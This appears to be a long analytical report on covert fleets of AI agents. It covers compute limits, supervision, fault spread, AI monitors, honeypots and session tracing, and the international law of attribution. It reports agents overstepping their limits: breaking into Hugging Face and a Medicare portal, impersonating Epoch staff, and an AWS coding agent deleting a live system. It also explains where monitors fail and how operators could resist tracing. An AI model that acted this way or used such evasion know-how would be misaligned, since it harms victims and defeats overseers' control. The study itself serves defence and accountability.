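| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Agents the Blackwell chips could run | H100 equivalents for a billion agents | Power for a billion agents |
|---|---|---|---|
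| 8,000 | 1 billion | 8 million | 9 gigawatts |
| 25,000 | 300 million | 27 million | 30 gigawatts |
| 128,000 | 25 million | 320 million | 350 gigawatts |

The chip totals treat the Blackwell chips as 8 million H100 equivalents, and the power figures assume the same power per unit of computing as OpenAI's data centres. Coding agents typically read about 25,000 tokens per request, and long sessions can reach several hundred thousand, so the simple estimate of 4 million chips is close to a minimum for agents of this size. For comparison, Epoch AI says all AI computing worldwide used tens of gigawatts in mid-2026.

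The energy used per task allows a rough check of the table's first row. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives a range from several to tens of watt-hours for an agent's task. If a billion agents each did twenty tasks a day at 10 watt-hours per task, they would use about 8 gigawatts, which is close to the figure in that row.

The world's capacity to run agents is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that it had grown 4.6 times in a year. If chips that could run 25 million long-context agents at the end of 2025 grew in number and speed at that rate, they could run a billion by about the middle of 2028, but only if no one else used any of them.

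Cost may limit the number of agents more than hardware does. Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million tokens written. An agent that wrote 20 tokens a second all day would cost about $7 a day, and a billion would cost $2.5 trillion a year, not counting the tokens they read. The US Army already worries about such costs with far fewer agents. In DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, Wayne Sok, a product manager for the Army's cyber defences, warns companies that a pilot project that looks great but ends in an inflated bill will be a problem.

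### Why a hidden force has to be smaller

Even at the minimum of 5.6 gigawatts, a government would have to hide about three times the electrical capacity that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. It would also have to hide the purchase of the chips. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. China's share of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be about 2 million, half of what the simplest estimate requires. Only the United States had enough chips on its own territory, and its government would have had to take them from paying customers, who would notice.

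Small forces are much easier to hide. One chip serves 250 agents under the simple estimate, but only about three under the most demanding row of the table. A force of 30,000 agents would therefore need between 120 and about 10,000 chips, which a state could place in a commercial data centre without attracting attention. A million agents would need between 4,000 and 320,000, and the upper figure is roughly the number of chips in Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Anthropic rents. A government could not hide a site that large, though it could perhaps disguise it as an ordinary business.

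An operator could try to get around this by planting agents that stay dormant until needed. A dormant agent uses almost no computing power, so the operator could plant far more agents than it could run at once. But activating a billion of them together would require as many chips as running any other billion agents. If the operator activated only a few at a time, only those few would add to its force at that moment.

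More agents also mean more chances of discovery. Suppose a defender has a one-in-a-million chance of noticing any given agent on any given day. With a thousand agents, the first discovery would take nearly three years on average. With a million, there would be an average of one discovery a day, and with a billion, a thousand a day. An investigator needs only one well-preserved copy to start looking for others that behave the same way.

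These limits suggest that a covert force is more likely to number in the thousands or hundreds of thousands than in the billions, and that most of the difficulties of supervising it would arise long before it reached a billion agents. The limits apply less to a state that does not care who sees its agents.

### Supervisors, and a thousand faults a day

Moltbook had about 90 agents per person. At that ratio, a billion agents would need 11 million supervisors. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, according to Epoch AI. But the ratio measures how many accounts people registered, not how many agents they could watch, and nobody knows how many of the 17,000 people who owned agents were watching them.

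Two other cases give ratios of agents to people based on actual work. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, the human operator accounted for about 3 to 5 per cent of the time, so one person could have kept 20 to 30 agents busy. OpenAI's agents worked 5.7 eight-hour shifts a day for each researcher, the equivalent of about two agents running around the clock.

| Basis of the ratio | Agents per person | People for a billion agents |
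|---|---|---|
| Accounts on Moltbook | about 90 | 11 million |
| Approvals in the GTG-1002 campaign | 20 to 30 | 33 to 50 million |
| Agent work per OpenAI researcher | about 2 | about 530 million |

The first two rows give the number of people on duty at any moment. Covering a whole week with people who work 40 hours would take about four times as many. The last row overstates the number of people needed, because OpenAI's researchers have other work and could probably supervise more agents if that were their only job. Still, the gap between the rows is a reason not to treat Moltbook's ratio as a measure of how many agents one person can control.

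The number of people needed can also be estimated from how often agents need help. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, reports OpenAI's finding that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's agents completed 35 per cent of such tasks. If each of a billion agents attempted one a day with the same results, people would have to make at least 175 million interventions a day. At ten minutes each, that is a full day's work for 3.6 million people, not counting any time spent reviewing failed tasks.

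Serious faults would be rarer but would need more attention. If each agent caused one per million days of work, a single agent would cause one about every 2,700 years on average, but a billion agents would cause about a thousand a day.

The rate of one in a million is an assumption, and it can only be checked roughly. By October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents, in a review that went back to November 2025. If it had run 30,000 agents every day during those eleven months, the rate would be one affected organisation for every 100,000 agent-days, ten times the assumed rate. OpenAI may have run many more agents than that, and some of the incidents were minor. But the comparison gives no reason to think that one in a million is pessimistic.

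Someone would then have to find out what went wrong. Three outside investigators spent six days and about $400,000 in computing credits on the Hugging Face break-in. Starting a thousand investigations of that size every day would occupy 18,000 people at a time and cost $400 million a day in computing alone. Most faults would be simpler to investigate, but a covert operator could not hire outsiders to do it.

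### How faults spread between agents

A thousand faults a day would be manageable, though expensive, if they arrived steadily and independently. But agents that run on the same model do not fail independently. A document or server response that misleads one copy will probably mislead many of the others that encounter it. Faults would also average a thousand a day if ten million agents failed together once every 27 years and none failed in between. Staff hired to handle a thousand faults a day could not handle ten million at once, and they would have had no earlier faults to practice on.

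Using several different models helps less than one might expect. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of many language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If an operator bought the best model from each of several companies, those models would still share some weaknesses.

Faults can also pass from agent to agent. Wiz found that anyone could rewrite existing posts on Moltbook, which thousands of agents read and might treat as instructions. Some agents had sent one another passwords for OpenAI's services in private messages, so the leak at Moltbook also endangered accounts at OpenAI. Whether such a fault dies out depends on how many other agents each affected agent passes it to. If the average is a half, one fault leads to about two cases in total. If the average is two and each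 step takes a minute, the fault could in principle reach a billion agents in half an hour, the time within which OpenAI hopes to alert its staff to a sign of trouble.

A central coordinator can catch some of these errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that agents working in parallel without checking one another amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, while a central coordinator held this to 4.4 times. These were small teams on test problems, so the exact figures will not carry over to large populations. But the result is a problem for a covert operator, because coordination requires messages and covert agents have to keep those to a minimum.

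Agents on the same side can get in one another's way even when neither is faulty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) uses the term miscoordination for cases where agents with the same goals fail to work together. For example, two agencies of one government might each place agents in the same foreign ministry. If the first agency's agent makes a mistake and the ministry cleans its network, the second agency could lose an agent that had been there undetected for a year. Or one agent might find an unknown program that hides and copies itself, mistake it for an enemy, and remove it. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of agents, so a thousand times as many agents makes about a million times as many pairs, although only agents that meet in the same network can interfere with each other.

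Human intelligence services deal with this by reluctantly telling one another where they are working. The equivalent for AI agents would be a register of every agent's location and task. Each agent would have to report its position, which a hidden agent should avoid doing. The register would also be worth more to an adversary than any single agent, because a leak like Moltbook's would expose every agent at once.

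Instructions change as agents hand work to other agents. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) identified 14 ways that teams of agents failed, based on records of their work. Agents ignored part of their task, lost track of earlier conversation, withheld information that another agent needed, or drifted from the original goal without asking for clarification.

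Such losses add up in a large hierarchy. Suppose a commander tells ten agents never to enter a hospital's network, each of them passes its orders to ten more, and so on. It takes nine handovers to reach a billion agents. If each handover preserves the restriction 99 per cent of the time, about 86 million agents at the bottom will lack it. At 99.9 per cent, about 9 million will lack it. The losses would also be clustered, since a single omission at the first handover would remove the restriction for 100 million agents. An operator can avoid this by building restrictions into every copy, but only those it thought of before release.

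Recall is the last safeguard, and it depends on reaching the agents. DefenseScoop reports that for Project Griffin, a programme of defensive agents on the Army's own network, the Army requires administrators to have a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds, a function to undo what an agent has done, and a complete record of every action. None of these would work reliably on agents that hide in someone else's network and rarely communicate.

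A recall order that reached 99.9 per cent of a billion agents would leave a million running. Each agent would also have to be sure that the order was genuine. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in October 2026 agents in another organisation's evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. An agent that obeys anyone who claims to be in charge is easy to hijack, but one that requires strong proof may ignore a real order sent in a hurry over a damaged connection. Giving agents an expiry date avoids the need for a message, but it can't stop them before that date.

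### Whether AI can supervise AI

People cannot watch a billion agents, but other agents might be able to. If each supervising agent watched 100 others, a billion workers would need 10 million supervisors. Those supervisors would need 100,000 supervisors of their own, who would in turn need 1,000. A human staff could oversee the 1,000 at the top.

AI monitors would relieve people of most of the reading. They do not get tired, can follow every agent at once, and can stop one within seconds. OpenAI believes its current monitor would have raised the alarm before the Hugging Face break-in. For routine faults, such as an agent that repeats the same step or runs up costs, a monitor would probably do better than a tired human.

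A model performs roughly as many operations to read a token as to write one, so a monitor that was as large as the workers' model and read everything they wrote would roughly double the simple estimate, to 8 million chips. A monitor a tenth of the size would add only 10 per cent, but it would be monitoring agents more capable than itself.

The main weakness is that the monitor and the worker may make the same mistake. Suppose there are a thousand serious faults a day and a monitor misses 1 per cent of them, which leaves ten. A second monitor that independently missed 1 per cent would reduce this to one every ten days. But if it missed half of those ten, because both monitors had learned from similar data, five a day would remain, fifty times as many as with an independent monitor.

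Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled themselves, even after accounting for how good the models were. A supervisor built on the same model as its workers may therefore judge their bad plans reasonable, and might even join in. Hardly any of the agents that saw the attack on Hugging Face refused to take part, and none reported it.

A supervisor also needs judgement, which current models often lack at work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own office, including the two that lead its capabilities index. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Checking work can be easier than doing it, so the result doesn't rule out AI supervisors. But deciding whether an unusual action is clever or dangerous is closer to the work the models did badly.

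Human spot checks would catch too few errors. Even if staff reviewed the complete records of 100,000 agents every day, they would cover only one in 10,000 of a billion agents. At a rate of one serious fault per million agent-days, they would find about one fault every ten days and miss about 10,000 others in that time. Monitors can direct staff to suspicious cases, but only to the ones they detect, and they also raise false alarms.

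Some of these weaknesses have remedies. An operator can use monitors from a different developer, show them different evidence, and test them regularly with faults that staff have planted. It can also rely on limits that involve no judgement, such as a network connection that physically cannot reach a hospital. A company that runs its own data centre can do all of this.

A covert operator can do much less monitoring. A monitor at headquarters receives only what the hidden agents report, which would be very little under requirements like ECHOTRIBBLE's. A monitor installed alongside each agent could watch it without sending messages, but it would take up space on the same machine and make the agent easier to find. The operator would be tempted to save space by using one model for both jobs, but then whatever misled the agent would probably mislead its monitor too.

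## Detecting agents and tracing them to their owners

Noticing an attack, recognising that an AI agent is carrying it out and finding the agent's owner are separate tasks, and investigators often manage only some of them. Hugging Face noticed its intruders in July 2026 and correctly described them as an autonomous agent system, but learned whose agents they were only when OpenAI got in touch. Dream could tell from the working files that agents had attacked Taiwan, but nobody has publicly established who deployed them. The agency that runs Australia's Medicare system was unaware of any attack until it read an email from OpenAI.

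A defender who detects an intrusion can often stop it without knowing whether a person or an agent is responsible, since closing a stolen account works equally well against both. Recognising an agent helps mainly with finding its owner, because the agent's model may run on the servers of a company that keeps records.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a billion agents are active online and a million of them are hostile. These numbers are illustrative and far larger than any group of agents that researchers have studied. Suppose also that a detector catches 99 per cent of the hostile agents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

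| | Hostile agents | Harmless agents |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 |
| Flagged | 990,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Not flagged | 10,000 | 989,010,000 |

The detector raises about 11 million alarms, and only 9 per cent of them are right. If staff spent ten minutes on each alarm, checking them all would take about 229,000 people a full working day.

Most of the detector's alarms are false because the base rate, the share of agents that are hostile, is only one in a thousand. If one agent in ten were hostile, 92 per cent of its alarms would be right. Catching every hostile agent would barely help, since it would add only 10,000 correct alarms to the 11 million. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would make 91 per cent of the alarms right.

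A second, equally good check on every flagged agent would have nearly the same effect, but only if the two checks made independent mistakes. Their mistakes would often overlap, since a company's own security-testing agent that triggers the first check is likely to trigger the second.

Nobody can watch all the world's agents, and the base rate of hostile agents differs between defenders. Hostile agents probably make up a much larger share of the agents a foreign ministry encounters than of those a bakery encounters, so the same alarm deserves more attention at the ministry.

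The 99 per cent catch rate is also generous. In his July 2026 review, Siddik found that nobody had established how well any detection method works against agents that keep relocating, or how many false alarms it would raise. Hugging Face had reported intruders that did this, moving their control channels between public services and working from many short-lived sandboxes, so any one machine held only part of the evidence. Hugging Face caught them, but one success is not enough to estimate how many similar groups escape notice.

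Siddik also found it unclear when records are enough to tell an agent from a skilled human. He selected the literature by himself and did not search it exhaustively, so he may have missed a relevant test.

The think tank that forecast highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs) has proposed ways to detect them. Security software commonly looks for known traces, such as a particular file or internet address, which an adaptable agent could change. The think tank suggests looking instead at sequences of actions, including how an agent combines its tools, what it tries after a failure and whether it checks that a break-in has worked. It also proposes that AI developers, cloud companies and victims pool their records, because each might have evidence of only part of a campaign.

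Researchers could run early versions of such agents in closed test networks to look for typical sequences. But the think tank concedes that reliable patterns may not exist, and that patterns found in one HACCA may not apply to another. It describes its countermeasures as starting points, so they provide no measured detection rate for the calculation.

### What outsiders can see

Most of the records that would help belong to AI developers and cloud companies. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked how much an outsider could detect using open-source intelligence, meaning analysis of information anyone can lawfully obtain. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 experts in AI, cybersecurity and investigation. They studied AI systems that have escaped human control and excluded deliberate misuse, so the signals they describe fit a runaway military agent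 better than one following orders.

They list twelve signals, and rate each for how feasible it is to collect and how valuable it would be.

| Signal | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations published by users in which an AI manipulates or disobeys | High | High |
| Far more work than the task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial goal | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
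| Plausible explanations that conceal what a system is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other machines | Low | High |
| Purchasing records, budgets and official filings | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code stores, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Suppliers' security records | Medium | Medium |
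| Habits in agents' infrastructure, such as a preferred cloud company | Medium | Medium |
| Odd chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low |

The ratings are expert judgements, and nobody has tested the signals against a confirmed case of lost control. Constant activity scores lowest because it is easy to imitate. An agent's appearance on unexpected machines is the signal that would best reveal that it is copying itself, but it is among the hardest to collect. Bollinger and colleagues think a regulator with access to companies' data could collect it well.

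The experts had most confidence in monitoring traffic to the companies that run models. An advanced agent needs a model for each step of its reasoning, and a small number of cloud companies run most of the best models. Bollinger and colleagues state that outsiders could monitor this traffic without privileged access. That seems too optimistic, because they also write that the cloud companies are the ones that can see the traffic, and they recommend arrangements for sharing the data. An agent that carries its own model would produce no such traffic.

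Bollinger and colleagues describe how the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected more than 183,000 published conversations and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period. People are more likely to publish a conversation that alarmed them, so these figures don't measure the share of all conversations that go wrong. A covert operator would have no reason to publish its agents' conversations.

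Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open sources can reveal anomalies and help make the case for access to private records, but on their own cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They expect outsiders to see less as more agents run on their owners' machines. They also think that ordinary agents working in companies and public bodies deserve attention first. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was supposed to fix a routine bug instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

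### Decoys that attract agents

A decoy, or honeypot, is a deliberately vulnerable system with no legitimate users. Decoys largely avoid the base-rate problem in detecting hostile activity, because almost anyone who tries to break into one has hostile intent. It is harder to tell which intruders are AI agents.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr, 2024) describes a decoy server that uses two tests to detect AI agents. It presents visitors with hidden instructions that a language model may follow but an ordinary attack program would ignore, and it measures how quickly they respond. In about three months, the server recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks, of which eight may have come from agents.

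By December 2025, the public dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16,629,593 interactions. Fourteen visitors had passed the first of two tests and counted as potential agents, and three had passed both and counted as confirmed agents. These three connected from Hong Kong, Poland and Singapore, but those are only the locations of the machines they used.

A single test that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of interactions would have produced about 166,000 false alarms alongside those 14 potential agents. Requiring visitors to pass both tests makes false alarms less likely, but may also exclude real agents.

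The original trial and the later total both had roughly one potential agent per million interactions, even though spies were using agents against real targets by September 2025. One reason may be that a decoy on the open internet mostly attracts attackers who try every machine they find, whereas GTG-1002's operators chose their targets. Developers also increasingly train models to ignore instructions planted by strangers. The counts are therefore a minimum for one kind of attack in 2025, and they exclude all the campaigns of 2026.

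Decoys inside an organisation's network are more likely to encounter a covert agent, because the agent has already targeted that organisation. The HACCA think tank recommends such decoys, along with false passwords that trigger an alarm when used. It cites an experiment in which AI attackers spent about 90 per cent of their commands on decoys. That would waste an attacker's time and give defenders longer to study it. But some agents can recognise a decoy and leave, so an undisturbed decoy is weak evidence that no agent came.

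*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoys that gather information about the agents they catch. One decoy offers what look like valuable login details, but the agent has to write a short explanation before it can have them. Models tend to differ in the words they choose, how they organise the text and which details they include. Other features of the decoy reveal how the agent's framework, or harness, behaves.

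The researchers correctly identified the model from 15 candidates in about 90 per cent of cases, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. In a separate test, they correctly identified the harness from four candidates in 92 per cent of cases. When they told agents to give a false model name, the agents' writing still helped to identify the model.

These results apply to models whose writing the researchers had already collected. A model that a state had built or heavily retrained in secret would not be among the candidates, and the method might match it to the wrong model. Even a correct match doesn't identify an agent's owner, because thousands of customers may use the same model. But it can tell investigators which company to ask, something they did not know after the Taiwan intrusion.

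### Matching an agent to an account

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) try to trace an agent to the account that pays for its model. The difficulty is what they call an accountability gap. The victim can see what the agent did but not whose account it used. The company that hosts the model has the account details and a record of every request, but cannot tell which of its many simultaneous sessions attacked the victim. Hugging Face and OpenAI faced this gap until they compared evidence.

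Investigators can already bridge the gap with server logs, payment records and court orders, as Chocron and colleagues acknowledge. But each case needs its own investigation, and they expect agents to cause incidents faster than people can work through them. They propose a quicker method, run by an authority such as a police force or a platform's abuse team:

1. The authority places a marker in something the agent is about to read, such as a reply to its message or a file on a server it is searching.
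2. It records when the agent read the marker, then sends the marker and a short time window to the companies that host models.
3. Each company searches the sessions that were active in that window.
4. A company that finds matches ranks them, and then either deals with the customers itself or passes the results to the authority for further investigation.

The authority never sees other customers' conversations, because the search happens inside the company. If the agent does not accept messages, the authority has to leave a marker where it predicts the agent will go next, and the search will find no match if that prediction is wrong.

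If the operator isn't hiding, the marker can be a random code, which is very unlikely to appear in any other session. In the tests with conversations and practice websites, the researchers recovered every code they planted.

Against a hostile operator, they instead use ordinary features of the content that the agent needs for its work, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. One feature is not enough, because many sessions might involve an angry caller. The authority secretly draws several features from a longer list, and the company looks for sessions that contain most of them. There are 142,506 ways to draw five features from a list of thirty, and an operator who knows the whole list still doesn't know which five to look for.

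The researchers tested this with about 200,000 AI-written conversations, a similar number of real web pages, and an agent that attacked 15 practice websites. The table shows their results when a session had to contain three or four of five features to count as a match. The last column shows the results when the operator knew the list of features and tried to defeat the method.

| What the agent was doing | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Marked sessions found despite resistance |
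|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 93.9% |
| Talking to people | 96.4% | 1.5% | 19.2% |
| Attacking practice websites | 96.4% | 3.6% | 71.4% |

Resistance worked best in conversations, which are short and contain each feature in few places. When the researchers used nine features instead of five, they found about 85 per cent of the marked conversations despite the same resistance. Resisting also made the agent worse at its job. In a separate test with six features, the hacking agent solved 17 per cent of its challenges, down from 39 per cent. An operator might accept that loss to stay hidden, particularly if it is a state that has the resources to try again.

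### How far a match can lead

False matches are another case of the base-rate problem. If a company had a million sessions active in the time window, a false match rate of 1.5 per cent would produce 15,000 innocent candidates and at most a few guilty ones. In a stricter test, Chocron and colleagues drew nine features and required six to match. This test wrongly matched 0.2 per cent of unmarked conversations but found only 79 per cent of the marked ones. At that false match rate, a million sessions would still produce 2,000 innocent candidates.

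The authority could repeat the process with a new draw and keep only the accounts that matched both times. If the errors were independent, about four innocent accounts would remain, and the company would find the right account 62 per cent of the time. In practice, more innocent accounts would probably remain, because a customer whose conversations resemble the marked ones on Monday may well have similar conversations on Tuesday.

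The tests also leave some doubt about how well the method would work in practice. None used a commercial provider's own records. The researchers measured false matches for the hacking agent on only 150 sessions, and the agent ran on a small model. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the marked ones easier to recognise.

A larger limitation for covert operations is that the method depends on a company that hosts the model, keeps records and agrees to search them. Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose owners run the model on their own machines, so the method could not trace an ECHOTRIBBLE agent that carried its model into an air-gapped network. Chocron and colleagues also assume that the company is honest, but a government may influence companies in its territory. If an American agency asked a Chinese company to help expose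 Chinese spies, it would probably get no answer, and the same is probably true of a Chinese request to an American company.

The method would have suited GTG-1002 much better, because that group used accounts with an American company. It might also have shortened OpenAI's nine-day delay in the Hugging Face case, if Hugging Face had known to send OpenAI a marker.

Even a correct match identifies only an account, which may be stolen or registered under a false name, so investigators would still have to identify the person and any state behind it. How much proof a government needs before acting on the result is a legal question.

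A government could also misuse the method by placing a marker on a banned newspaper's website and asking companies which customers' agents had read the page. Chocron and colleagues want companies to accept requests only from authorised bodies, keep a record of each one, and review matches before acting on them. These safeguards work only if the authorised bodies are trustworthy.

### Identity schemes for agents

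Governments or companies could require agents to identify themselves in advance, instead of tracing them after an incident. An agent would carry a digital certificate, as a secure website does, to prove that a known operator is responsible for it. The HACCA think tank suggests that banks and payment companies could let only registered agents open accounts or make payments above a certain size. At present, even large cloud companies usually check little more than a customer's means of payment.

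Honest operators would benefit most from certificates. A travel company's agent could use one to prove to an airline that it was not a scraper or a fraudster, and the airline would know whom to call if the agent misbehaved. In the Medicare breach, the Australian agency could have used a certificate to identify the agent as OpenAI's at once, if it had noticed the agent and the agent had shown its certificate.

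A covert operator will not register its agents under its own name, but the scheme could still help to find them by reducing the number of agents that need checking. In the earlier example, suppose that 90 per cent of the harmless agents register and the detector examines only the rest. False alarms fall from about 10 million to about 1 million, and the share of alarms that are correct rises from 9 per cent to 50 per cent.

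This improvement depends on hostile agents being unable to get certificates, but a state could probably get them. Ukraine's security service set up a working logistics company in Russia for Operation Spiderweb, and a front company that could register an agent would be much easier to create. An intruder could also hijack an agent that already had a certificate. If defenders stopped examining registered agents, the scheme would give covert operators a safe place to hide. The scheme would probably work better against criminals with little money than against intelligence services.

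Registration would also reduce the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. If an agent had to show its owner's identity to every website it visited, it would leave a record of everything its owner had asked it to read. Chocron and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method requires neither universal registration nor constant identification. A certificate could instead confirm only that an operator had registered, while a third party held the operator's name and would release it under a court order. But thieves and governments would both want the third party's list of names, and it could leak, as Moltbook's database did.

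Students, hobbyists and dissidents may be unable or afraid to register. In the example, the 10 per cent of harmless agents that stayed outside the scheme would number nearly 100 million, and every false alarm would involve one of them. If websites then refused unregistered agents, the owners of these agents would lose access to services, while a state that registered its agents through a front company would keep it.

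## Who answers for a covert AI operation

Suppose a state at war sends a hidden AI agent to disable its enemy's air-defence network. On the way, the agent enters the computers of a water utility in a neutral country, mistakes them for part of the enemy's system and shuts them down, leaving a city without running water for two days. The neutral government will want to know whether the attacking state is legally responsible and whether a court could convict anyone. The hardest part may be finding out that an agent caused the shutdown, which the government has to do first.

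### When the agent's act is the state's own

The international law of state responsibility determines when conduct counts as a state's own. Its main text is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them widely.

Under Article 4, anything a state organ does in its official role is the state's own act, and the armed forces are a state organ. Rule 15 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential study by independent experts, applies the same principle to cyber operations. An AI agent, like a missile, is not itself an organ, but the military unit that released it is. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak et al., 2026) therefore argues that when a military cyber command fields an autonomous system, it makes no difference whether a person or a machine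 took a given step. This seems right, and it makes the shutdown of the utility the attacking state's act.

A state that ordered its agent to stay out of neutral countries may still have to answer for what the agent does there. Under Article 7, an organ's conduct remains the state's even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The Commission had officials in mind, so a government could argue that a straying agent is a faulty machine and not a disobedient organ. That would not help it much, because the unit still chose to release the machine. The government would have a stronger case if an enemy had taken over the agent, or if copies were still spreading a year after it tried to recall them, because its lawyers could then argue that the release no longer caused the damage.

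The neutral country must also show that the state broke an obligation. Cutting off a foreign city's water would probably violate its country's sovereignty, although Britain has argued that international law has no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations. The neutral country could also rely on the law of neutrality. A Hague Convention of 1907 forbids states at war to move troops or munitions across neutral territory, but allows a neutral country to leave its telegraph and telephone lines open to both sides. Lawyers disagree about which rule applies to an attack that only passes through neutral networks, but this matters less here because the agent ran on the utility's own computers and disabled them.

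The answer may change if a private company released the agent. Csernatoni and Pawlak think contractors and proxies may be among the first to use offensive agents. Article 8 attributes a private group's conduct to a state only if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the particular operation. It held that paying, organising and equipping the rebels, and even selecting their targets, was not enough. A government could try to avoid responsibility by giving a company money and a general aim and leaving the rest to the company's agents. But if it instructs the company to carry out a specific attack, it is responsible for that attack under Article 8.

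The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was not acting for the United States under either test. Australia could complain that the United States had failed in its duty to stop harm coming from its territory, but that duty generally depends on what a government knows, and even OpenAI did not know about the break-in for weeks.

### What a victim would have to prove

The utility's engineers would notice the shutdown quickly but might take it for an ordinary fault. Even finding the agent and tracing its messages to a foreign ministry's server would not be enough to attribute the shutdown to that state. The Tallinn Manual calls such a link "usually insufficient evidence", since somebody else may have hijacked the server.

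Malik and colleagues divide the proof of responsibility into three levels. At the technical level, several independent traces have to point to one state's system. At the operational level, a record has to identify the unit or commander who configured and activated it. At the command level, the evidence has to show that the commander knew, or should have known, what kinds of acts the system would carry out.

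The paper applies these levels to Stuxnet, NotPetya and Volt Typhoon. The technical evidence is strong for Stuxnet, settled for NotPetya and weak for Volt Typhoon. The paper finds no public evidence that meets the operational or legal level in any of the three cases, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that legal attribution was "resolvable". Its operational level also requires more than Article 4, under which the neutral government has to show that some part of the attacking state released the agent but does not need the signed order.

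International law has no single standard of proof for such disputes. The International Court of Justice has asked for "fully conclusive" evidence of exceptionally grave charges, but has also accepted circumstantial evidence when the other state controlled the facts. The court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, so governments usually have to judge the evidence themselves. A government that responds with countermeasures, meaning acts that would normally be unlawful, breaks the law itself if it has blamed the wrong country. The accused government's denial would not settle the matter, because a state whose agent deletes itself may not know what the agent did.

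### The water utility under the laws of war

The laws of war apply because the attacking state is at war. Their main text is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds all states. In peacetime, when many covert cyber operations take place, the neutral country would have to rely on general rules such as those on sovereignty and the use of force.

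Which rules apply depends largely on whether the shutdown was an "attack". The Tallinn Manual defines a cyber attack as an operation expected to cause injury, death, damage or destruction. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Manual's experts disagreed about a system that stops working without physical damage. If the pumps merely stopped and engineers could restart them, some lawyers would say that there was no attack and that the strictest rules did not apply.

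If it was an attack, the rule of distinction allows the attacker to aim only at military objectives, and a neutral city's water utility is not one. A deliberate strike on it would be illegal. A mistaken strike might not be, depending on whether the attacker took the precautions required by Article 57. The people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and they must cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

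The strongest legal objection to requirements like ECHOTRIBBLE's is that a commander can hardly cancel an attack by an agent he cannot hear from or reach. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but a shell flies for seconds towards a place someone chose in advance, while an agent may spend weeks choosing its own route. The objection is weaker if the agent has tight built-in limits and an early expiry date.

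Outsiders could see that the taps were dry, but they could not judge the attacking state's precautions without the instructions, the list of permitted targets and the results of any rehearsal, all of which the state would keep secret.

Article 36 requires states to examine, before they use a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. Agents are hard to review this way because, as Csernatoni and Pawlak observe, a system that passes an assessment today may behave differently in another environment next month. If an agent builds a new version of itself for each type of device, the review would presumably need to cover how it builds them. Nayak and colleagues state that no country has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, so some may have reviewed such weapons without announcing it, and a state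 that skipped the review would probably be found out only through a leak or a later investigation.

### Perfidy and drones in civilian lorries

Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means gaining their trust by pretending to be entitled to legal protection and then betraying that trust. The article lists pretending to be a civilian as one example. Ruses such as camouflage and decoys are lawful.

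Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb hid drones in lorries that looked like ordinary freight. Some argue that this was feigning civilian status, since Russian guards left the lorries alone only because they seemed civilian. Others compare the lorries to camouflage and point out that the drones were visibly weapons by the time they attacked. Article 37 prohibits feigning civilian status to kill, injure or capture people, but not to destroy equipment, and Spiderweb's targets were parked aircraft. The operation therefore probably did not violate Article 37, unless the disguise led to deaths or injuries among Russian personnel.

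The same reasoning applies to the drones Israel hid in Iran, except that Israel has not joined the protocol and is bound only by the customary rule. An attack on a staffed radar is more likely to kill people than one on a parked bomber, so the question of perfidy is harder to avoid.

Critics can object to the method even if it is not perfidious. States at war must take constant care to spare civilians, and drivers who do not know they are carrying explosives can neither consent nor protect themselves. A breach in such cases would be comparatively easy to discover, because lorries, leases and witnesses remain.

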